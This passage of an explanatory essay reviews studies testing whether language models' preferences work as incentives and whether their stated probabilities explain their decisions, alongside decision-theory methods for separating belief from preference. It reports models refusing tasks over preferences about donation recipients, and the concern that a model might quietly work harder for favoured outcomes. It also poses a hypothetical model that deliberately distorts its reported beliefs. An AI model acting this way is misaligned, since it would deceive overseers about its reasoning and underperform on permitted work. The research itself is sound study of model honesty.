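Some of the refusals are evidence about whether the models connected their answers with the donations. Slama and colleagues ran 500 of the BoolQ questions without the technique they otherwise used to prevent refusals, and had another language model classify the reasons the models gave for refusing. The model they call E gave not supporting the recipient as a reason almost only when it ranked that recipient low, so it apparently sometimes treated a correct answer as a form of support. Its accuracy on the main task was still unrelated to its preferences, but the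 refusals make it unlikely that this was because model E never connected its answers with the donations.

Disbelief also can't easily explain the results for model D, which tended to answer less accurately for recipients it preferred and refused more often on their behalf. A model that expects its answers to have no effect on donations should show no pattern. To show a reversed pattern, it would have to believe that correct answers harm the recipient, and nothing in the prompt suggests that. More likely, a name in the prompt can affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to any goal. If so, the small positive effects in the other two models may not reflect preferences either.

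Slama and colleagues do not report asking the models how likely a donation was or whether being careful would improve an answer. They acknowledge that models may recognize such prompts as research, but they consider the effect on the results unclear. A model that took the competition for an experiment would have no reason to expect any donation. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum to study automatic responses, which may have made the models less likely to work out the consequences of a careful answer.

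### Writing for a prize

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used tasks on which models have more room to improve. They tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models first chose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices.

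The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

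If the outcomes had worked as incentives, the entries for preferred outcomes should have won more often. The judges could not separate more than half of the 8,400 pairs. In the remaining pairs, entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger differences in utility did not reliably produce larger differences in quality. In an additional check, the models solved 57.7% of programming problems for preferred outcomes, 59.5% for dispreferred ones and 57.3% with no incentive.

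Zhou and Ackerman showed that the judges could detect better writing. They offered funding for care at a children's hospital in every prompt and added a strong appeal for effort to half of them. Entries written after the appeal won 76.8% of the time. Entries written by models told they were "world-class" at the task, instead of "skilled", won 61.2% of the time. The ordinary entries therefore left room for improvement, but entries for highly ranked outcomes were no better.

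The prize gives a model a reason to write better only if it believes that the competition is real, that extra effort would improve the entry, that a better entry is more likely to win, and that the sponsor would deliver the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman do not report measuring any of these beliefs. Models write better when a user appeals for effort, but they could do this without expecting to win anything. The prompts also left out how many people were competing, and in a large competition a somewhat better essay hardly changes the chance of winning.

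Some of the outcomes are hard to believe as prizes. A writing competition's sponsor could perhaps pay to rescue a few pandas, but not for a nationwide ban on abortion, one of the policies in the study. Credibility may also vary with utility. In the three areas that involve saving lives, the highly ranked outcomes often save more lives, such as 1,000 people saved from terminal illness instead of one. Suppose a model values saving 1,000 people five times as much as saving one, but thinks the sponsor has a 2% chance of saving 1,000 and a 10% chance of saving one. The expected benefit of winning is the same (5 × 0.02 = 1 × 0.10), so the model has no more reason to work for the outcome it prefers. This exact balance is unlikely to hold across every model and area. General disbelief would explain the flat result more simply, because it would make all the prizes close to worthless.

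### The harmful prizes

Zhou and Ackerman's best evidence against the objection that the models disbelieved the prompt comes from harmful outcomes. With refusals removed, entries written for harmful outcomes beat entries written for a competition with no sponsor or funded outcome only 40.5% of the time (35.7% to 45.3%), and they did worst among grant abstracts, at 29.9%. The description of the outcome therefore affected the models' writing. If they wrote worse because they thought a poor entry would make the harm less likely, they should also have thought a good entry would make a benefit more likely. General disbelief would then be a poor explanation for the missing effect of preferred outcomes.

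But models might write worse for a harmful cause without considering whether they could win. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and such training could produce reluctance whenever the subject appears. Similarly, a person might write a weak essay for a contest whose sponsor they despise, even if they were certain to lose. In the support formula, this reluctance belongs in c and would remain if the believed effect were zero. The comparison shows that the models noticed the harmful outcomes, but it can't show that they expected their writing to cause those outcomes. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by varying the stated chance of winning.

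Expected utility also predicts some difference in effort between good and bad prizes. A harmful outcome is worse than no outcome, so a model that believes the competition is real has a reason to hold back. Saving one cockroach is presumably a little better than saving nothing, so the model has a reason to try. If it has no reason to limit its effort, it should write as well for one cockroach as for 60 people. This would explain why harmful prizes affect writing quality but the ranking of good prizes doesn't.

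The models' room for improvement is a problem for this explanation. A model that wanted the prize and could try harder with no downside should have done so without a special appeal, and these models did not. To keep the explanation, we have to suppose that effort has some downside for the model, or that the model did not think of a better essay as something it could choose to write. The second possibility resembles the failures in the greenhouse simulations, where models did not make effective repairs because they had not found them.

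Zhou and Ackerman also let the models reason before writing essays, in case they had needed a chance to consider the stakes, but preferred outcomes still made no difference. The researchers have said that, in this reasoning, the models seldom suspected the scenario and more often took it at face value. This makes it less likely that the models dismissed the competition as fake, but it leaves open how much they thought extra effort would improve their chances.

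The study is fairly strong evidence about behavior, although Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models of the time because of the cost. Offering these models a preferred outcome did not improve their work on these tasks, which is some reassurance against the worry that a model will quietly write better grant proposals for the nationalities it favors. Zhou and Ackerman also conclude that preferences from forced choices do not act as incentives, and suggest that such preferences are not "desires" of the kind that motivate living creatures. That conclusion follows only if the models believed that extra effort was a way to get the outcome.

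### Preference, belief and support on the same pairs

As reported, none of these three studies measures a model's preference for an end, its belief about a means, and its support for that means on the same pairs.

| Test | Preference for the end | Causal belief | Support for the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues, Markov processes | Utilities of the final states | Probabilities in the analysis, with no report that they came from the model | Utilities of the starting states |
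| Slama and colleagues, donation advice | Rankings of recipients | No measure | Recommendations and refusals |
| Slama and colleagues, tasks | Rankings of recipients | No measure | Accuracy and refusals |
| Zhou and Ackerman, competitions | Utilities of funded outcomes | No measure | Quality of the writing |

Okcu and colleagues came closer in their grid experiment because they estimated the model's beliefs. But they inferred its values from its moves, so they had no separate measure of its preferences.

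## Can choices alone tell a doubtful belief from a weak preference?

Suppose an action has a disutility of 2 and is the only way to achieve an end. A doubtful model values the end at 10 but gives the action only a 10% chance of achieving it. The expected benefit is 1, so the model rejects the action. A model with a weak preference gives the action a 50% chance but values the end at only 3. Its expected benefit is 1.5, so it also rejects the action. An experimenter who sees only the rejection can't tell which model they are testing.

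Offering the action at other costs reveals the product of probability and value, but neither number separately. The doubtful model accepts whenever the cost is below 1, and the lukewarm model whenever it is below 1.5. If the lukewarm model valued the end at 2, its cutoff would also be 1, and the two models would give the same answer at every cost. This is an *identification problem*: more than one combination of belief and preference fits the same choices. But if both models became certain that the action works, the doubtful model would accept it at any cost up to 10, and the lukewarm model only up to 2.

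### Measuring belief with bets

Classical decision theory deals with the problem by adding choices between bets. In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey developed a method that starts with a proposition the agent considers equally likely to be true or false. Suppose an agent prefers outcome X to outcome Y but doesn't care whether it gets "X if the coin lands heads, Y otherwise" or "Y if it lands heads, X otherwise". The agent must then give heads a probability of 0.5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, this works only if the proposition is "ethically neutral", which means that the agent doesn't care how the coin lands apart from the outcome it brings.

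Gambles on the coin can then measure an agent's utilities, much as the gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam did, and those utilities can be used to measure its other beliefs. For example, utilities might run from 0 for the worst outcome to 10 for the best. If the agent is indifferent between an outcome worth 2.5 and a bet that gives the best outcome if road deaths fall and the worst if they don't, it assigns a probability of 0.25 to a fall in road deaths.

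The statistician Leonard Savage generalized the approach in 1954. He showed that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, they fit only one set of probabilities and one scale of utilities, apart from the scale's zero point and unit. One condition concerns acts that each have the same consequence whatever happens. As *Context-dependent Utilities* explains, the agent's preference between two such acts, given some event, must not depend on which event it is.

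Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a simpler method in 1963, which *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) describes as using known chances as a yardstick. A roulette wheel has agreed odds, so it can be used to measure an agent's probabilities for a horse race, which has none. If an agent is indifferent between winning a prize when a certain horse wins and winning the same prize with a known chance of 0.3, then 0.3 is the agent's probability for that horse.

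An experimenter could tell the doubtful and lukewarm models that somebody will carry out the action, then offer each model a choice between two bets that pay $100 to an animal shelter. The first pays if the end comes about, and the second pays if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. The doubtful model prefers the bet on the end when the urn has 5 red balls, prefers the urn when it has 15, and is indifferent at 10. The lukewarm model is indifferent at 50. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much either model values the donation. If a model values it at g, gives the end probability p, and has a chance q of drawing a red ball, it is indifferent when p × g = q × g. The g cancels out, leaving p = q.

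Once the experimenter knows each model's beliefs, they can calculate how much it values the end. Both models accept the action up to a cost of 1, and dividing that cost by the believed effect gives a value of 1/0.1 = 10 for the doubtful model and 1/0.5 = 2 for the lukewarm one. For speed cameras, the experimenter would need to measure two beliefs, the chance that deaths fall with new cameras and the chance that they fall without them, because the believed effect is the difference between the two.

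The method assumes that the agent is coherent. Anscombe and Aumann require it to maximize expected utility when the chances are known, and to be indifferent to whether the horse race or the roulette comes first. People often violate such conditions. In a problem from Daniel Ellsberg, they prefer bets with known chances to bets with unknown ones. A model with the same preference might value a bet that deaths will fall the same as a bet on drawing a red ball when 30 out of 100 are red, and a bet that deaths won't fall the same as one when 50 are red. An experimenter who offers both bets can detect this kind of failure, because the two numbers should add up to 100.

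### When the prize is worth more in one case than another

The other assumption is that the prize is worth the same to the agent whichever event occurs. When it isn't, the agent has *state-dependent utility*, and the beliefs inferred from its bets can be badly wrong without any sign of the error.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralyzed by an illness. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money means much more to her if they can enjoy it together, so she will pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way would conclude that she gives recovery a 90% chance. Her price is consistent with her real belief if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well.

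The same thing can happen with the urn. Let the prize be worth g₁ if the end comes about and g₀ if it doesn't. The agent is then indifferent when the chance of a red ball is

q = p × g₁ / [p × g₁ + (1 − p) × g₀]

which equals p only if g₁ and g₀ are the same (or if p is 0 or 1). Suppose the doubtful model values the prize nine times as much if the end comes about. With p = 0.1, q is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5. The experimenter would record a belief of 50%, divide the cutoff of 1 by it, and conclude that the model values the end at 2. He would have mistaken the doubtful model for the lukewarm one.

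Offering the opposite bet does not reveal the mistake, because the model would match it with 50 red balls and the two numbers would add up to 100. Savage's condition doesn't exclude the mistake either. It requires an agent to rank consequences in the same order whatever happens, and the wife in Tsakas's example always prefers more money to less, though the strength of her preference changes. More choices among such bets would not help, because the choices depend only on the product of each state's probability and its utilities. Tsakas shows that one can therefore substitute any other nonzero probabilities, rescale the utilities in each state to compensate, and predict exactly the same choices. In a letter to Aumann, Savage called the problem serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

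Every version predicts the same choices, so some theorists replied that the ambiguity is harmless. That is reasonable if the goal is prediction. But Tsakas imagines an employer who relies on the wife's opinion and will renew her husband's contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%. The employer needs to know her belief, and a figure of 90% would mislead him. A means-ends test also has to identify the belief, because its purpose is to find out why the model rejected the action.

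Means-ends tests are also especially prone to this problem because they concern outcomes the model cares about. Suppose the prize is a donation to a road-safety charity, and the model considers the money half as useful if deaths are already falling. Its choices would then imply a belief of 33% when its actual belief is 50%, making it seem more sceptical than it is. A prize unrelated to the end, such as the shelter donation, reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Finding a suitable prize is a more basic difficulty. Experiments on people usually assume that subjects prefer more money to less. Yamin and colleagues argue that any specific assumption of this kind is hard to justify for a language model, and that it is difficult to offer a model an incentive it has reason to believe in.

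### Behavior that fits any preference

Bets give definite answers if the agent is coherent and the prize has a constant value. But without an assumption about the agent's rationality, we can't determine what it wants even from complete knowledge of its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for programs that try to learn people's goals from their behavior.

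They describe an agent with two components. A *reward function* gives a score to each action in each situation, and a *planner* turns those scores into behavior. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases, so a mistaken belief about cameras would belong to it. The observer is assumed to know what the agent would do in every situation. Yet for any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behavior, which proves the claim.

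A model that rejects cameras but supports safer junctions might prefer fewer deaths and doubt that cameras work. It might also have no preferences and give these answers by habit. It might prefer whatever it does, with a reward of 1 for each choice, including rejecting cameras and supporting safer junctions. It might even prefer more deaths but pursue them so badly that it usually recommends preventing them.

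Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this fails here when an account's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that fits has to generate the behavior, so it can't be much simpler than the behavior itself. Accounts in which the agent wants nothing, or wants whatever it does, add only a few instructions to a program that generates the behavior, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes very little code, so simplicity can't be used to tell whether the agent wants fewer deaths or more.

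A realistic account, by contrast, is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally but do not prove it, and the whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. But even if the realistic account turns out to be short, the reversed account is still a problem for using simplicity to choose between accounts.

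Nobody would seriously propose that a model wants road deaths and keeps failing to cause them. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. From this agreement, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they act, which observation alone could not have taught them. They call these *normative assumptions*. The result doesn't rule out inferring preferences, but an experimenter has to add some such assumption to the data.

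### Assuming coherence in order to test it

The usual assumption is that the agent is rational, perhaps with some random error, but this is what a means-ends test is supposed to check. Suppose a model values fewer road deaths at 10 points, dislikes cameras by 2 points, and rejects them. An experimenter who assumes that the model is coherent can infer that its believed effect is below 0.2. Checking the rejection against this belief could never reveal preference incoherence, because the experimenter derived the belief from the rejection. The two would fit even if the model actually put the effect at 0.6 and ignored its own estimate.

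Ramsey's later view of probability makes the circularity explicit. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from 1929, he gave up his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximize expected utility. A probability in this sense may help predict choices, but it makes little sense to ask whether the agent failed to act on it.

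Choices alone can still reveal some kinds of incoherence. If a model prefers cameras to lower speed limits, lower limits to safer junctions, and safer junctions to cameras, no fixed probabilities and utilities will explain its answers. The urn bets that add up to 80 are another example. A means-ends gap is different, because we can nearly always explain it by assuming the model believes the means has a small enough effect on the end.

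### Getting out of the circle

The most direct remedy is to measure the belief separately. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this for medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask a model how likely a patient is to have a condition and, in a separate context, whether it would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then estimate how bad the model considers a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

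The diagnoses alone would not be enough to tell a doubtful belief from a weak preference. Setting deferral aside, suppose a model is indifferent between diagnosing an illness in a particular patient and not diagnosing it. The model could put the chance of illness at 20% and consider a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1, or it could put the chance at 50% and consider the two errors equally bad.

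If the test uses probabilities that the model reports, the model can fail, because one set of costs has to fit its decisions about all the patients. Yamin and colleagues count how often the decision matches the one implied by the reported probability and the estimated costs. Using these reports adds the assumption that they reflect the beliefs behind the decisions. The reports are also model output, so by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument they can't validate themselves. The formula used to estimate the costs assumes that the model mostly avoids expected harm but makes random errors, so the estimates would mean little for a thoroughly incoherent model.

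Another remedy is to change the belief and see how the choices change. If good evidence raises both models' estimates of the action's success to 80%, the doubtful model's cutoff rises from 1 to 8 and the lukewarm model's from 1 to 1.6. Dividing these new cutoffs by 0.8 gives the values, 10 and 2. Dividing the original cutoff of 1 by each value then gives the original beliefs, 10% and 50%. The calculation works only if the evidence changes the belief by a known amount and doesn't change the preferences. An experimenter can also state a probability in the prompt, but this works only if the model accepts it.

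Economists have tried several versions of this with people, and Tsakas reviews their drawbacks. Asking for choices under hypothetical probabilities is cumbersome. Letting people influence the event works only if it hasn't happened yet. Giving them new information and seeing how their choices change takes many observations, though that matters less with a language model, which an experimenter can question thousands of times.

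Tsakas proposes asking about something in which the agent has no stake. In his example, the wife learns that a doctor predicts her husband's recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are worthless. Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she has no reason to care which kind of doctor it was, so her bets on that question should be reliable. Suppose her bets imply a 20% chance of "charlatan" if her husband recovers and a 60% chance if he doesn't. These figures average to 50% only if she now gives recovery a 25% chance. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery if the doctor is a charlatan is 0.2 × 0.25/0.5 = 10%. A charlatan's prediction carries no information, so this is also what she believed before she heard it. The basic method assumes that she accepts the 50% figure and updates her beliefs correctly, which is again a form of coherence.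 However, Tsakas notes that separate data on how she updates could correct for errors.

The experimenter can also restrict what preferences may depend on. Yamin and colleagues, who studied whether models act on their stated beliefs, let utility depend only on the action and the patient's true state, not on other details of the case. Without that limit, one could explain any behavior by saying that the model assigns a utility of 1 to whatever it does in each case, which is one of the empty accounts that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. With the limit, the experimenter can test reported probabilities without assuming any particular utilities.

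However, the restriction can make a real preference look like a belief. A model may support cameras more readily when the description mentions that the road runs past a school. If utility can depend only on whether there are cameras and whether deaths fall, the experimenter has to conclude that the model expects cameras to work better there. But the model may expect the same effect on every road and care more about the deaths of children. Yamin and colleagues knowingly accept this limitation. They argue that an outside observer can't distinguish the two explanations, and they choose to treat the difference as one of belief.

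## Do a model's reported beliefs explain its choices?

A model may put a patient's risk of heart disease at 30% and, in a separate context, decline to diagnose it. The estimate may explain the decision, or the two may be largely unrelated. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues propose two conditions that a reported probability should meet before anyone treats it as the belief behind a choice. It should reflect everything the model knows about the outcome that affects its choice, and the model's choices should shift systematically as the reported probability rises.

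### When a choice reveals more than the report

The first condition is *sufficiency*. Say a model reports a 30% risk for each of 100 patients, and in separate contexts it diagnoses 40 of them and clears the other 60. Thirty of the 100 turn out to be ill. If 30% is all the model believes about these patients, the illness rate should be about the same in both groups, with 12 ill patients among the 40 and 18 among the 60. Suppose instead that 20 of the 40 are ill and only 10 of the 60. Such an agent must, in Yamin and colleagues' phrase, "know more than they say", because the model's decisions reflect something in the medical records that its reports left out.

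They write the condition as

a ⊥ θ | P_E(θ | x)

where x is what the model sees, θ is the truth (ill or healthy), a is the model's action, and P_E is the probability it reports. The formula means that among cases with the same report, the action is statistically independent of the truth.

An experimenter can check this without knowing the model's utilities. In the expected-utility rule, what the model knows about a patient matters only through the probability of illness. Two patients with the same probability therefore have the same expected utility for every action, whether the model considers a missed illness twice as bad as a false alarm or fifty times as bad. The model may still treat the two differently by chance, but chance doesn't favor the patient who is actually ill. (This argument assumes that utility depends only on the action and the patient's true state.)

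The report doesn't have to be accurate either. If 60 of the 100 patients were ill, 30% would be a poor estimate, but the report could still be sufficient as long as the illness rate was 60% in both groups. Even a meaningless report can be sufficient. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model that reported random numbers and made random diagnoses would also pass, because neither answer would depend on the patients.

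### When choices follow the report

The second condition, *monotonicity*, excludes that model. With two actions, it requires the model to diagnose at least as often when it reports a higher risk. With three actions, the rule has to be more complicated. A model that can also defer may do so more often as the risk rises from 5% to 40%, then less often as the risk approaches certainty. Yamin and colleagues therefore combine the actions into one index, which must not fall as the report rises from p to p′:

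Σ q_a(p) · d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) · d_a

Here q_a(p) is how often the model takes action a when it reports p, and d_a is how much more useful that action is for an ill patient than for a healthy one. Suppose d_a is 0 for clearing a patient, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing.

| Reported risk | Clears | Defers | Diagnoses | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.40 |
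| 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.65 |

Deferrals rise and then fall, but the index rises at every step. The d values come from the model's utilities, which the researchers don't know, so they search for any set of d values that would make the index rise at every step. The model fails only if no such set exists.

Neither condition requires perfect rationality. Yamin and colleagues allow for an agent that generally prefers actions with higher expected utility but chooses partly at random or stays close to a default way of behaving. They prove that a model meets both conditions if and only if its answers could have come from such an agent whose belief is the probability the model reported.

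A model can meet both conditions and still misreport its beliefs, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model could deliberately halve every probability before reporting it. Its reports would lose no information, because anyone who knew about the halving could double them, and it would still diagnose more often as the reported probability rose. But anyone who took the reports at face value would misestimate the model's utilities. If the model diagnoses whenever it believes the risk is above 40%, it treats a missed illness as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm (0.6/0.4). The experimenter would see it diagnose whenever it reports more than 20%, and would infer that it treats a missed illness as 4 times as bad (0.8/0.2).

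### Results from four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to four diagnostic tasks. Two used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used probability networks that a pediatric expert had built for children with fever or persistent crying. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, counting the two GPT-5 settings as separate models. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions.

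Sufficiency failed in all 16 pairs of model and task. To measure how badly, the researchers trained a statistical program to predict the true condition from the report alone, then from the report and the model's choice together. If the report is sufficient, adding the choice should not improve the predictions.

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error when the choice is added | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
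|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The violations were small on average for the stronger models, but they varied by task. Adding DeepSeek's choices reduced the error by 22% for heart disease and not at all for diabetes, so a model's reported beliefs can be nearly sufficient for one illness but leave out a good deal for another.

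Choices rose strictly with the reported risk in 9 of the 16 pairs. In 6 others, the results were consistent with choices that never fell as the reported risk rose, but the researchers couldn't confirm a rise at every step. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated this pattern. The researchers scored each pair by the smallest rise between neighboring groups of reports, so a pair can score low even if the report strongly influenced the choices. For example, a model with a sharp threshold might diagnose almost nobody below it and almost everybody above it, which would make most of the steps tiny.

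The sufficiency failures may also occur because a single report is an imprecise measurement of the model's belief. Suppose a model correctly believes that half of its patients have a 20% risk of illness and half have a 60% risk, and it diagnoses only the second group. Its reports are noisy, so it sometimes writes 40% for patients in either group. Among patients with a report of 40%, those it diagnoses have a 60% illness rate and the others have a 20% rate. Sufficiency fails even though the model acted on its beliefs and concealed nothing.

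### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder assume that a model has one unobserved degree of belief, z, about each case, and that every answer reflects it imperfectly. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome.

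Of the 16 questions about each case, three asked how likely the fact was, in the form of a number, a verbal scale or a range. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Smolin and Wilder assume that the reported number is scattered around z and that the chance of a "yes" to decision j follows

log[ P(yes) / P(no) ] = α_j + β_j · log[ z / (1 − z) ]

with β_j greater than zero. A stronger belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely, while α_j and β_j allow each question to have its own threshold and its own amount of randomness. These restrictions give the exercise its content, since a sufficiently flexible formula could use a single number to encode any behavior.

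The researchers then hid all 13 decisions in new cases, inferred z from the three probability answers, and predicted the decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. The predictions for these models also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two domains and applied it to the third.

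Asking a model for one probability is simpler than asking it 16 questions, and for the best models that single report recovered more than 90% of the predictive performance above chance that all the other answers together provided. It did much worse for weak models. The reported probability is therefore a good, if slightly noisy, measure of whatever drives a capable model's decisions. Smolin and Wilder also ran their own version of the sufficiency test, using the inferred z instead of a single report, and found average violations below 5% for highly capable models. Their test was easier to pass, though, because they inferred z partly from the decisions they were testing.

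A model can have a stable belief and still use it in ways that look inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder wrote some of the decisions in three equivalent forms. For example, they might tell the model to screen a patient if the risk is at least 33.3%, tell it that missing the disease is twice as bad as a needless screening, or offer it a bet that gains 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. Anyone who maximizes the expected score should switch from "no" to "yes" at the same probability in all three. The strongest models came close to doing so, but weaker models used different thresholds for different wordings and often required a higher probability before they would bet.

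A weak model might therefore report a 60% risk and turn down the bet, even though accepting has an expected gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. If it reliably accepts at 75%, its choices still depend on its belief, but with a higher threshold than expected gain implies. Smolin and Wilder note that a reluctance to bet could also be ordinary risk aversion. In a means-ends test, it is more informative to check whether a weak model's support rises with its reported belief than whether any one choice exactly fits the reported number.

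### Beliefs that change with the reasoning

A model's reported probability depends heavily on the reasoning it has just written. To test whether its decisions also depend on that reasoning, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write 20 pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. After each piece, they asked all 16 questions separately. Reports and decisions predicted each other better when both followed the same piece of reasoning, but the predictions still had some success when they followed different pieces about the same case.

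When the belief and the choice are asked for in separate contexts, the model can reason its way to a different belief in each. It might settle on 60% when asked about cameras' effect and 40% when asked whether to support them, and each answer could be coherent with the reasoning before it. Repeating both questions many times and comparing the averages reduces this problem.

Models are even worse at keeping something in mind that appears nowhere in the text. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly pick one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers asked, in a copy of the conversation, which one the model had picked. The answer changed at least once in nearly every game. A belief about a patient should be more stable, since the model can form it again from the same medical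 record.

### Bets against the model's own forecast

Other studies find a much looser connection between what models report and what they do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would earn at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's confidence, then gave it the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the market implies 50%, and against it if the market implies 85%.

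Each model bet on the side its stated confidence favored at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. When the models had to maximize a logarithmic utility, which penalizes large losses, most of their bets were further from the ideal on average than betting nothing would have been. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they were not simply unable to do the arithmetic. The bets were not random either, because the sides each model chose under the logarithmic goal were highly correlated with those it chose under a simpler goal.

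Part of the mismatch may come from the market's probability, which the models did not see when they stated their confidence. A sensible forecaster might adopt that probability, especially since the prompt called the market fair, and would then have no reason to prefer either side of the bet. But this doesn't easily explain why the models chose the same side so consistently. They may have bet on whatever they thought would probably happen, without considering the market's probability. A model that gives an event a 70% chance would then bet on it even when the market gives it 85%, which is more a mistake about how to bet than about how likely the event is.

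Pal and colleagues find two explanations plausible. The standard ways of measuring confidence may miss the belief that the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. Their models were also older and mostly weaker than the best ones in Smolin and Wilder's study. Pal and colleagues check whether each bet is correct given the model's stated confidence, while Smolin and Wilder use a looser standard that allows each question its own threshold.

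Pal and colleagues also checked whether models defend their confident answers more than their doubtful ones when a user says they are wrong. The models did so to a moderate degree. The confidence they stated in words was far better *calibrated* than the confidence computed from their token probabilities, meaning that it matched the share of correct answers much more closely. But it was worse at predicting which answers they would defend. An experimenter therefore can't validate a reported belief just by checking it against the facts.

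In a related experiment, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1 point for a correct answer, took away λ points for a wrong one, and let them decline to answer for 0 points. A model maximizes its expected score by answering only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. But the models almost never declined, even when the penalty was large. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's average confidence was 67%, and its decisions matched the rule only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

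Wang and colleagues conclude that models often fail to turn what they know about their own uncertainty into sensible decisions. But their rule assumes that the model values the points. Developers train models to answer questions, and a model that values answering but not imaginary points could be 67% confident and still answer every question. Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem by not assuming particular utilities. Their monotonicity test would be largely uninformative here, though, because the models made nearly the same choice every time.

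In some settings, the size of a model's bet indicates how likely the model is to be right. In a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet a fictional currency on their predictions. They were right about 99% of the time when they bet at least 40,000 coins, and much less often when they bet small amounts. The models' bets therefore probably depend on what they know, though the study doesn't establish that the stakes would match a separately reported probability.

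A close match between report and choice can also be misleading. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The reports tracked the models' commitment to an answer more than its correctness. If the same were true of reported beliefs about cameras, a model that had already settled on supporting cameras would report that they work, and its report would predict its choice well without explaining it.

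### Breaking the rules of probability

Reported probabilities can also conflict with each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked, in separate sessions, how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. One model gave a 40% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. The last figure should equal the sum of the other two, 78.33%.

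Someone betting at these odds could guarantee a profit. They could buy two bets for a total of $0.7833, one that pays $1 if the small fall happens and one that pays $1 if the small rise happens, then sell a single bet for $0.8167 that pays $1 if either happens. The payouts cancel, which leaves a profit of about 3 cents. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*, and one exists whenever probabilities are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar at stake. That profit ranged from 0.2 cents for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least.

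Irrelevant details in the questions could increase incoherence tenfold, and adding the company's name and a news headline made it considerably worse. Questions about real policies usually include a lot of such detail.

The errors can follow a pattern. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 broke probability rules in much the same way as people do. They suggest that the models behave as if they pulled each probability toward 50%, which gives

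reported probability = [N / (N + 2β)] × underlying probability + β / (N + 2β)

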